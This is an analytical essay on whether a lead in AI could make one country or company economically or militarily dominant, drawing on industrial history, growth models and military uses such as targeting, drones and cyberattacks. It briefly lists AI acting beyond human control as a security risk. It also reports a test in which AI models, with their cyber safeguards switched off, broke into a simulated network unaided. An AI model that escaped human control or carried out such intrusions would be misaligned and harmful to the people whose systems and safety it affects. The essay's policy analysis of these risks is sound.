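Before the First World War, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in much of the rest of the chemical industry, but Germany did not have the world's most productive economy. It grew quickly and had slightly passed Britain in total manufacturing by 1913, yet its manufacturing per person was still only about two-thirds of the American level. According to Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen's review, Ding argues that this was because the United States did better at spreading basic chemical processes across many industries.

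Germany's lead in chemistry did have great military value. In the First World War, the British blockade cut off Germany's imports of Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives and fertilizer. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which helped the country fight on for four years. Ding's theory is about economic growth, so it could be right and still miss a case where a lead in one technology matters a great deal in war.

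In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them, because its companies were winning in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but Japan never did. Ding argues that computers spread more widely through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. David Kang replies in the same collection that Japan had too few people, and that its governments later avoided necessary reforms.

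Ding says Japan's challenge was real, since its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. These two figures can't be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent per person would give a total of only about 43 percent. The higher total probably reflects a very strong yen. Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to match its total output, so Kang's explanation seems at least as good as Ding's. The case still counts against the idea that leading in a few industries is enough.

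### Why China's size did not protect it

China produced a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1800, far more than any other country. Yet Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade. In 1860 British and French troops captured Beijing.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley uses cases like this to argue that a country's power in a conflict depends on its net resources, meaning what remains after it has paid to feed, govern and police its own people. Most measures of power instead add up gross resources, such as output, population or number of soldiers, so they can overstate the power of a huge, poor country, which may have very little left over. Nobody can measure these costs directly across two centuries, so Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP)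 by its GDP per person.

The same idea can be applied to Bairoch's figures by multiplying a country's share of world manufacturing by its manufacturing per person. China scored almost three times as high as Britain in 1800, but by 1860 Britain scored about 16 times as high as China, although their shares of world manufacturing were then practically equal. The First Opium War came between these dates, when Britain's lead was probably much smaller, so wealth per person can't be the whole explanation for Britain's victory. Britain also had steam-powered gunboats that could go up Chinese rivers, and China had no modern navy to meet them. Later the Qing government had to spend enormous sums putting down the Taiping Rebellion, which is the kind of cost that Beckley subtracts. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt blame the dynasty's decline on its failure to industrialize, reform its bureaucracy and restore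 its legitimacy.

Beckley's measure also puts China further behind the United States today than total output does. Kang points out that China, with four times as many people, would need only a quarter of America's output per person to equal its total output. To equal America's score on Beckley's measure, China would need half of America's output per person, or twice America's total output. Ding puts China's GDP at around 65 percent of America's, which would give China only about a tenth of the American score.

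AI could raise this kind of power very quickly. If AI workers doubled a country's output and its population stayed the same, its score would quadruple. AI workers need chips and electricity, but they don't need pensions, schools or police. But a government might have to support many people who had lost their jobs. The formula may also not apply to an economy run largely by machines, even though it fits the last two centuries.

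### The cost of staying ahead

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt write that empires exhaust themselves more often than they fall to an outside enemy. Their best example of a technological lead that backfired is HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906. It was the first battleship to carry only large guns, and it made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while also introducing old-age pensions. An AI leader could face the same problem if a breakthrough made its existing chips or models much less valuable.

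Under one proposed trilemma, a great power can afford only two of three things: technological leadership, military commitments around the world and generous welfare. Britain's government debt reached about 249 percent of GDP in 1945, and over the following decades it gave up most of its empire. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defense. China pays for AI through state banks and debt, so it faces similar pressure. Ferguson had made a similar argument earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describing the only limits on the AI race as financial and physical.

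In a reply to the essay, the economist Andrew Watt objects that debt isn't a crushing burden for a government that borrows in its own currency. He argues that the real question is how a country divides its workers, materials and energy. This distinction helps explain Britain's position after 1945, when it owed large sums abroad and needed dollars it couldn't print. In 1956 American financial pressure helped force it out of the Suez Canal zone. The United States owes dollars, so no foreign government could put it in quite the same position. It could still run short of electricity or skilled workers, or lose public support for spending so much on AI. The trilemma seems more convincing as a claim about politics and real resources than as a prediction of bankruptcy.

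### How well the comparison fits AI

AI could make a transition much faster than the earlier ones. The Atlantic Council considers AI comparable in importance to the industrial changes of the late nineteenth century but says it is moving far faster. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, partly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild the factories. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different in kind, since it can replace workers and might drive its own spread. If AI could do the work of the engineers whom Ding considers so important, a shortage of trained people would no longer hold back adoption. But companies would still have to build factories and power plants, and governments would still have to approve many of them.

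Leads in AI are also much shorter than Britain's industrial lead, which lasted for generations over most of the world because industry was slow to spread. Bénétrix and co-authors found that less industrialized countries tended to catch up in manufacturing only between 1920 and 1990. Chinese AI companies trail American ones by months. If Ding is right, a lead of months in the best models would matter less than which country put AI to use most widely, and he thinks the United States is better placed to do that. An intelligence explosion, in which AI carries out the research needed to improve itself, could overturn this conclusion, because none of the earlier technologies could do that.

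The history of war is another reason for caution. Britain and the United States reached the height of their power after long wars had ruined or weakened their rivals. A war between today's great powers could destroy the leader along with everyone else, so an AI leader, unlike the Dutch or the British, would have to gain its position without such a war or find a way to survive one.

This evidence comes from only three successful cases and a few failures, and scholars developed their theories with those cases already in mind. It casts doubt on the idea that a technical lead automatically brings dominance, but it doesn't rule out that an unprecedented technology could have unprecedented effects. Weaker states were much more vulnerable to the leading power. Britain never governed France or Russia, but it ruled India for almost two centuries and could impose treaties on China.

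## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Even at its industrial height, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. In an essay for Forethought, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could produce nearly all of the world's output. He argues that AI could make big economies grow faster than small ones, so an early lead would keep widening. He calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

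### Why a lead could keep widening

An economy that grows exponentially grows by the same percentage every year. If two countries both grow by 3 percent a year and one starts out 50 percent bigger, it stays 50 percent bigger. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises as the economy gets bigger.

For much of history, world output seems to have grown in a self-reinforcing cycle. More food supported more people, who had more ideas about how to grow food. The cycle broke down after about 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. Since then, countries have been able to buy more machines as they got richer, but not more people. AI that could do people's work would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, and their work would pay for still more chips and robots.

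Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* why this should make growth speed up. If a country doubled its machines and workers, its output should roughly double, since it could build a second copy of every factory. Some of the new workers would also do research. Ideas get harder to find, but by the best estimate for the United States, doubling research effort still raises productivity by about a quarter in the long run. Doubling everything would therefore multiply output by about 2.5, and each round of investment would pay for a proportionally bigger one.

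Davidson illustrates the effect with a simple equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 30 and the follower with 20, and they neither trade nor copy each other. If the leader's growth starts at 3 percent a year, the follower's starts at 2 percent. The leader's blow-up date comes after about 33 years, when the denominator of its fraction reaches zero and its output becomes infinite.

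| Share of the time to the leader's blow-up date | Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 17 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 99 percent | 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

The blow-up is a feature of the equation and not a forecast, because no real economy can produce an infinite amount. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a curve of this shape that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. It described the past well but didn't account for people choosing to have smaller families. An economy run by AI would also hit some limit, perhaps one that nobody has thought of.

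One country could outgrow another without any blow-up. In the example, the follower reaches each level of output about 17 years after the leader. If growth leveled off at one doubling every two years, a 17-year lead would put the leader more than eight doublings ahead, with over 99 percent of the two countries' combined output.

But size probably speeds up growth much less than this equation assumes. On the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use, a country 50 percent bigger would grow only about 14 percent faster. A leader that started at 3 percent growth would then need about a century to reach its blow-up date, unless AI also raised that starting rate.

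### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than many small ones. If every country got AGI at the same time and the rest of the world traded without the United States, the other countries would form the bigger economy and grow faster. By Davidson's equation, the American share of world output would fall from 25 percent to 17 percent halfway to the others' blow-up date, and to less than 5 percent nine-tenths of the way there. To outgrow everyone else, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before this kind of growth took over.

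Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. He points out that Britain's share rose about eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. America's 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States about 73 percent of world output. The same calculation would take China from about 20 percent to two-thirds.

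The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with Britain makes outgrowing the world look easier than it would be for the United States. Britain's rise took four centuries and began long before the steam engine. A country with 1 percent of world output can also increase its share eightfold without reducing other countries' shares very much. The United States would have to grow eight times as much as all other countries combined, including China, whose AI is only months behind.

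A bloc of countries might pass half of world output more easily than a single country could. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent, a majority they would lose if Australia left.

### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of these chips.

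Davidson replies that a leader could withstand a temporary loss. Suppose the United States had more than half of world output, and a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds. The United States would still have more than half of the world's output, and if its output was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in less than two years. Other countries would know this, so they might accept a trade deal that let the United States keep pulling ahead. The United States could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

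This reply assumes that everyone would lose equally, which seems unlikely. The other countries could still trade with one another, while the leader would have no one to trade with. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost a quarter of theirs, the leader would be left with 40 percent of the total. ASML could also refuse a bad offer, wait six months, and sell to a follower that had caught up in AI. The leader's threat to stop trading would be much stronger if nobody else would have comparable AI for years.

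### Keeping new technology at home

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Rivals can copy or steal AI models, but he is at least as interested in where companies would build things. AI might design an excellent robot, but someone still has to manufacture it, and most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn huge sums by showing workers in Germany, for example, how to make the robots in existing factories there. The German government could tax that production, and the robots would then build the next generation in Germany too.

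To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. That would make the United States poorer for a time while raising its share of world output. Few companies would give up these sales voluntarily, because the seller gets the money from a new product, while the whole country loses some of its lead when foreigners learn from it. Chinese companies might take over the lost customers. Many Americans would also dislike making friendly democracies poorer in order to dominate them.

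Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a group of allies that extended today's chip export controls to shut authoritarian countries out of AGI. The closest existing group is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar.

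According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and the workers themselves. The government eventually repealed the bans. They are right that the policy failed, but Britain kept its lead over most of the world because other countries had the designs long before they had the mines, railroads and trained workers to make full use of them. An AI leader might likewise stay ahead without perfect secrecy, unless its followers had good AI of their own.

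### A dangerous precedent

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

He gives several reasons why they might start anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might also share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that would not justify a second split. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons especially convincing.

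The argument about government applies well to one country but not to an alliance. The United States accounts for almost exactly half of the output of the six-member bloc described above. Once its allies had helped it outgrow China, it could outgrow them too with a little extra growth. Japan or Germany would have good reason to ask for guarantees before helping, such as a share in controlling the AI.

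### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking over most of the solar system's energy and materials. Technology must eventually stop improving, and the other countries' technology would then catch up. But if the leader had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, the others could still be far poorer.

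Space might do less to create dominance in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to take only about 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated this and raced to claim their own. It would get a larger share if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

He presents economic growth as a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, but seizing the solar system would be hard to describe that way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, forbids states to claim territory in space. Growth also wouldn't require energy from space for some time. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people now use, so energy use could double about ten times before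 exceeding it. Space would therefore probably matter only after one country had pulled far ahead or failed to.

### Whether a single company could do it

A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers could refuse any sale that helped competitors catch up. Davidson considers a company that gets a temporary monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The company would control almost all of the world's best thinking, but it would still need factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, or four times annual world output.

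He supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up in AI. If its robots and factories doubled in number every month, its capital would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. But he expects physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. At that pace, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

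Davidson later decided that he should have based his analysis on the more advanced AI that would exist at the end of an intelligence explosion, which might design machines that double much faster. He still thinks it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. Its own government would have strong reasons to step in, since an industry that large could produce a great many weapons. A national project might have the best chance, because it could combine a company's unity with a government's protection.

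### What economists expect

Mainstream forecasts are far lower. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper, by the economists who advise the American president, lists estimates of how much AI will raise GDP:

| Estimate | Increase in GDP | Period | Region |
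|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9 to 1.6 percent | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5 percent | 10 years | United States |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7 percent | 10 years | World |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) | 1 to 15 percent | 10 years | World |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20 to 45 percent | 10 years | United States |

Even the highest of these figures would not let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. An increase of 45 percent over ten years adds less than 4 percentage points to annual growth. If the United States got the full increase and other countries got nothing from AI, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

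The paper's list also includes an estimate of at least 45 percent by the economist Robin Hanson, which is easy to misread because it is growth per year, in a world where AI can do every human task. Over ten years, that rate would multiply output about 41 times. If the United States grew that fast while every other country's output stayed the same, it would have about 93 percent of world output after ten years. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, removes Hanson's number from the table and refers readers to a note.

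The difference between 33 and 93 percent comes mostly from whether AI can replace human labor completely. The other estimates assume that it can't, and the Council of Economic Advisers mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after AGI, but reasonable evidence that AI short of AGI would leave the world's economic balance roughly as it is.

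World economic growth has not yet sped up. According to Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*, the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.0 percent in 2026, down from an average of 3.5 percent in the two previous years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that demand for AI is lifting growth in countries throughout the technology supply chain, so the gains are not limited to the leading country.

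In the first half of 2025, AI investment added 1.3 percent to American GDP at an annual rate, which the Council of Economic Advisers takes as a sign that the lowest estimates are wrong. But this figure measures spending on data centers and software, and is weak evidence of how much more the economy will produce by using them. Productivity could also rise much later, as it did with computers, so slow growth now doesn't rule out fast growth later.

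### What could hold growth back

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. They thought none was decisive. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, puts the odds of such growth this century at perhaps slightly better than even.

How fast a country could grow by using AI depends heavily on what AI workers cost. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity if it was as efficient as a human brain. At that price, a country that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year without inventing anything new. If the AI needed ten times as much computation, the country would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate leaves out robots, and an industrial robot could cost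 about $100,000. However, chips have been getting cheaper, which makes rapid growth more likely over time.

Some tasks may also stay with people, because AI can't do them, the law forbids it, or nobody trusts AI to do them unsupervised. Workers would move into those tasks, and the amount they could do would limit how far the economy could grow. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, people still do a tenth of all tasks and output rises 100-fold. If people kept a quarter of tasks and AI's work was a poor substitute for theirs, output would rise only eightfold. Over 20 years, that is about 11 percent a year, which is extremely fast but not explosive. Yet if only the United States grew eightfold, that would be enough to give it the 73 percent of world output that Davidson imagines.

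Physical limits seem less serious. Only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and energy use could grow enormously. Construction takes time, but China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year, and AI could help people build faster. Erdil and Besiroglu still think some bottleneck, possibly an unexpected one, could keep growth from accelerating that much.

Bottlenecks would also affect who gets richer. If AI made software and engineering almost free, minerals, land and specialized machines would become more valuable by comparison. Countries that owned these could charge the leader more for them. The leader could therefore do nearly all of the world's thinking and still earn much less than 99 percent of the world's income.

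The leader would probably need to automate physical work as well as research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automating research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone. Combining it with a small amount of automation elsewhere might be enough. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, because discoveries in one field helped researchers in others and higher output paid for more research. As in Davidson's earlier model, the infinite growth is a mathematical result, so the six years are not a prediction.

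If they are right, the race to automate factories could matter as much as the race to build the best AI. China has much more manufacturing than the United States, so it might still be the first to deploy robots on a large scale even if it were a few months behind in AI.

### Whether poorer countries would catch up

Poor countries have sometimes grown faster than rich ones by adopting technology that others had invented. Japan and China did this in the twentieth century, and low wages at first helped them win export orders. AI could make catching up this way much harder, because cheap labor would be worth less once robots could do the same work.

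Low wages would also delay automation in poor countries. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money for an employer who pays workers $60,000, but not for one who pays $6,000. If the cost of robots halves every three years, the second employer will find them worthwhile about ten years after the first. If the rich country grew by 15 percent a year and the poor one by 4 percent during those ten years, the ratio of their outputs would nearly triple. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and often lack reliable electricity, which could lengthen the delay.

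The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, which was more than their share of the world economy, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent. The Council also cites Alonso and colleagues (2022), who expect rich and poor countries to move further apart if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. But many poor countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and AI could do some of the work of the engineers and managers they lack.

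Poor countries might still catch up after a long delay, especially if growth in the leading countries slowed once they had automated everything they could. In the meantime, poor countries would become more dependent on whoever sold them the technology. That would add to the leader's influence, but it would not help the leader overtake its main rivals, which have the money and engineers to automate their own economies.

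### What economic size would buy

A richer country can outspend its rivals on weapons. Suppose the leader in the first table spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces. At the start, the follower could match it by spending 4.5 percent of its own output. Once the leader was six times as big, the follower would have to spend 18 percent, which few countries have kept up outside a major war. Once the leader was 51 times as big, the follower couldn't match it even by spending everything it produced.

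A country with 60 percent of world output would have a big advantage, but the others could still keep up if they were frightened enough and worked together. If it had 98 percent, they could not compete with its spending. Passing Davidson's threshold of half of world output might let a leader begin to pull away, but would not by itself give it control over other countries. Even a country with an overwhelming economic lead would need time to turn its wealth into armed forces, as the United States did.

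A leading country could also use its wealth without fighting. It could lend money, buy foreign mines and companies, outbid other buyers for scarce materials, or offer its technology only to governments that cooperated. But ownership abroad depends on the host government. In the 1970s several oil-producing states took over the Western companies that had pumped their oil, even though the companies' home countries were much richer and better armed. A leading country might therefore need military force to keep what it had bought.

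The leading country might also choose to let others prosper. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, by common estimates. It then funded the rebuilding of Western Europe and helped Japan recover, and its share of world output fell as they grew. American leaders cared more about having prosperous allies against the Soviet Union than about maximizing their own country's share. A country that led in AI and faced a dangerous rival might well make the same choice.

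Wealth gives a country the least leverage over states with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States can't dictate to either. The leading country would have the most leverage over small, poor countries without nuclear weapons, which would need its technology and have little to offer in return.

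## How an AI lead could become military superiority

A state that led in AI could use it to improve the forces it already had, without waiting for its economy to outgrow the others. AI might help those forces find targets, plan campaigns, operate weapons without crews, break into enemy networks, invent new weapons or build more of the old ones. All of these would also require things that AI can't supply by itself.

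### Five national security problems

Jim Mitre, who directs research on emerging risks at RAND, and his colleague Joel Predd described five problems that AGI could create for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a US Senate subcommittee:

1. **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly produce a decisive new weapon and give a large advantage to whoever had it first.
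2. **Systemic shifts:** AGI might change what makes states powerful, and with it the global balance of power.
3. **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might teach people without training to make dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities:** An AI might act on its own, beyond human control.
5. **Instability:** The race for AGI might lead to war, even if states merely misjudged what their rivals could do.

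One state could become dominant through a wonder weapon or a systemic shift. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", a cyberattack that would completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate with its own. A systemic shift would be slower and broader. For example, if AI-assisted sensors could find almost anything, forces that rely on hiding would lose much of their value. If huge numbers of cheap weapons could overwhelm a few precise ones, countries with the most factories would gain an advantage. Mitre thinks the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

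In his chapter of RAND's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist James Fearon argues that wonder weapons and systemic shifts are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to make weapons. The same use of AI could also make domination harder, since a state with an AI lead might hesitate to coerce a weak state that had used AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of Mitre's views, easing one of the five problems could make another worse. For instance, a government that raced to get a wonder weapon first might frighten its rivals into attacking.

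### Targeting and planning

Armed forces choose targets by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and other reports, which AI can do much faster than human analysts. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is the best recent evidence of what this can achieve. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built on Palantir software that uses AI to help commanders handle intelligence and select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, and that the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader.

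The strikes did not settle the war, and nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to the campaign, because there is no way to know how many targets the attackers would have hit without it.

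Fast targeting also requires accurate information. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not properly updated its records. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's exact role remains unclear. To strike this quickly without such errors, a military would need up-to-date intelligence, enough people to check it, and thousands of bombs and missiles.

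AI could also help commanders plan further ahead than their opponents. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes military "traps", moves that look good at first and turn out badly only several steps later. For example, an army might move its supplies to a shorter road that the enemy can cut six moves later. A planner who can reliably see only five moves ahead will take the road, while one who can see six will avoid it. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a sudden difference on the battlefield.

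Better planning has limits. Fearon points out that if a general chose between lines of attack by flipping a coin in private, no AI could predict the choice before the order went out. War also depends on many facts that neither side knows. The better planner would still have an advantage, but it might be more like a very good general's than a chess program's against a beginner.

### Autonomous weapons in large numbers

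Pilots take a long time to train, but a country with software that could fly a drone as well as a pilot could copy that software onto as many drones as it could build. Fearon notes that drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Those drones relied heavily on human operators, so weapons that could fight without operators might have a much larger effect.

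Better software can't fully make up for a shortage of drones. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. By this rule, 1,000 drones, each four times as effective as the enemy's, would only match 2,000 enemy drones. The model assumes that every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, which is rarely true in real battles. But it suggests that China could offset much better American software by building more drones.

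A drone force also needs motors, batteries, chips and explosives. If the enemy jams its radio links, each drone must carry enough computing power to operate alone, but the best AI models are far too large to run on a small drone. The leader would have to compress much of those models' capability into smaller ones.

### Cyber operations

AI has recently become much better at breaking into computer networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.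 At that price, attacks on 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, a small sum for a government.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, though a government using its own AI for war would presumably do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage, and a well-defended military network would probably be harder to attack. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

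The test also suggests that a lead of about four months could make a very large difference in a narrow skill. An older OpenAI model, released in July, failed every attempt, while the newest one succeeded every time in November, although the older model might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. Such an advantage might not last long, since Chinese developers took only about five months to match an earlier American model in cyberattack capability.

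In a war, the most valuable targets for a cyberattack would be the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Fearon thinks a state could gain greatly, at least for a while, if it could shut down an enemy's systems while finding every intrusion in its own. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. The attacker would need a way into networks that the enemy may have disconnected from the internet, and detailed knowledge of unusual military equipment. Because the enemy could repair many of its systems, a cyberattack alone might disrupt its army for a few days without defeating it, so the attacker would also need forces ready to strike at once.

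### Weapons research and the arms industry

Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made a military science progress ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century of progress at today's pace. They list advances that could matter, including coatings that hide aircraft and ships from radar, longer-lasting batteries for drones, and methods of breaking codes. Some of the most important discoveries might be in fields that nobody is watching.

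Experts disagree about how likely such a speedup is. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold speedup. They contrast this with a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down if it made good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers might then keep those theories longer. Code-breaking may be one of the easiest fields to speed up because it needs mostly mathematics and computing, whereas a new aircraft coating needs laboratories, materials and flight tests.

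So far, research spending alone has not made any state dominant. In 2016 the United States spent about $78 billion on defense research and development, more than seven times the combined total of all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. China and Russia, which are not members, have continued to build forces that the United States takes very seriously.

Fearon thinks AGI's greatest military benefit may come from making the arms industry far more productive. A state that could build missiles, ships and drones several times as fast as its rivals could replace its losses while theirs mounted. AI might design simpler weapons, run factories and find shortages before they stopped production. The government would still have to buy machines and raw materials, change its purchasing rules and overcome resistance from companies and officials who preferred the old arrangements.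 In Fearon's view, success would depend more on how well a society and its government work than on the AI itself.

### Why the advantage would take time

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Mitre cites, Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. A country that can afford a new weapon may still fail to use it well, because using it well would mean giving up established habits and careers. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but its navy long treated them mainly as support for battleships, while the United States and Japan learned to use them as the center of a fleet.

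Many of the national security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Governments also may not have free access to the best AI, which private companies now develop. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even while the company's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. He thinks China's government has a more stable relationship with its technology companies.

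These delays could limit the effect of faster research. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and test, two years to put into mass production and one year to introduce into the armed forces. If AI shortened the first stage to a month and changed nothing else, the total would fall from eight years to just over three.

A leader with a six-month advantage in AI might keep it through those three years, because a follower would face the same delays and might deploy its own version six months after the leader did. But the follower would have three years to steal the design, prepare a defense or build more factories. The leader could avoid most of this delay by using AI in ways that needed only new software, such as better cyberattacks or better targeting for missiles it already had. It could also shorten the later stages if robots built the factories and AI operated the weapons, since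 there would be far fewer people to train.

### Whether AI favors attack or defense

A small lead could be very dangerous if AI made conquest easier, but Fearon expects that once more than one state has AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war. AI would let both sides find targets faster and hit them more accurately. An attacker trying to take territory has to move across open ground, where sensors can easily find it, while a defender can stay hidden and wait. In Ukraine, drones already inflict heavy losses on forces that move this way. Fearon acknowledges that the attacker would also get better at firing on the defender, but sees no reason why this should matter more than the defender's gains.

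AI-assisted hacking might make governments more cautious too. If both sides had it, neither could be sure that its own systems would work on the first day of a war. A complicated invasion has many parts that could fail, so Fearon thinks this uncertainty could slightly favor peace.

Fearon's argument is much weaker when only one side has the technology. Azerbaijan used drones to take territory from an opponent that was poorly prepared for them. Fearon also describes a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start. The United States could reduce this danger by spreading out its missile launchers and moving them often, but only if it did so in time.

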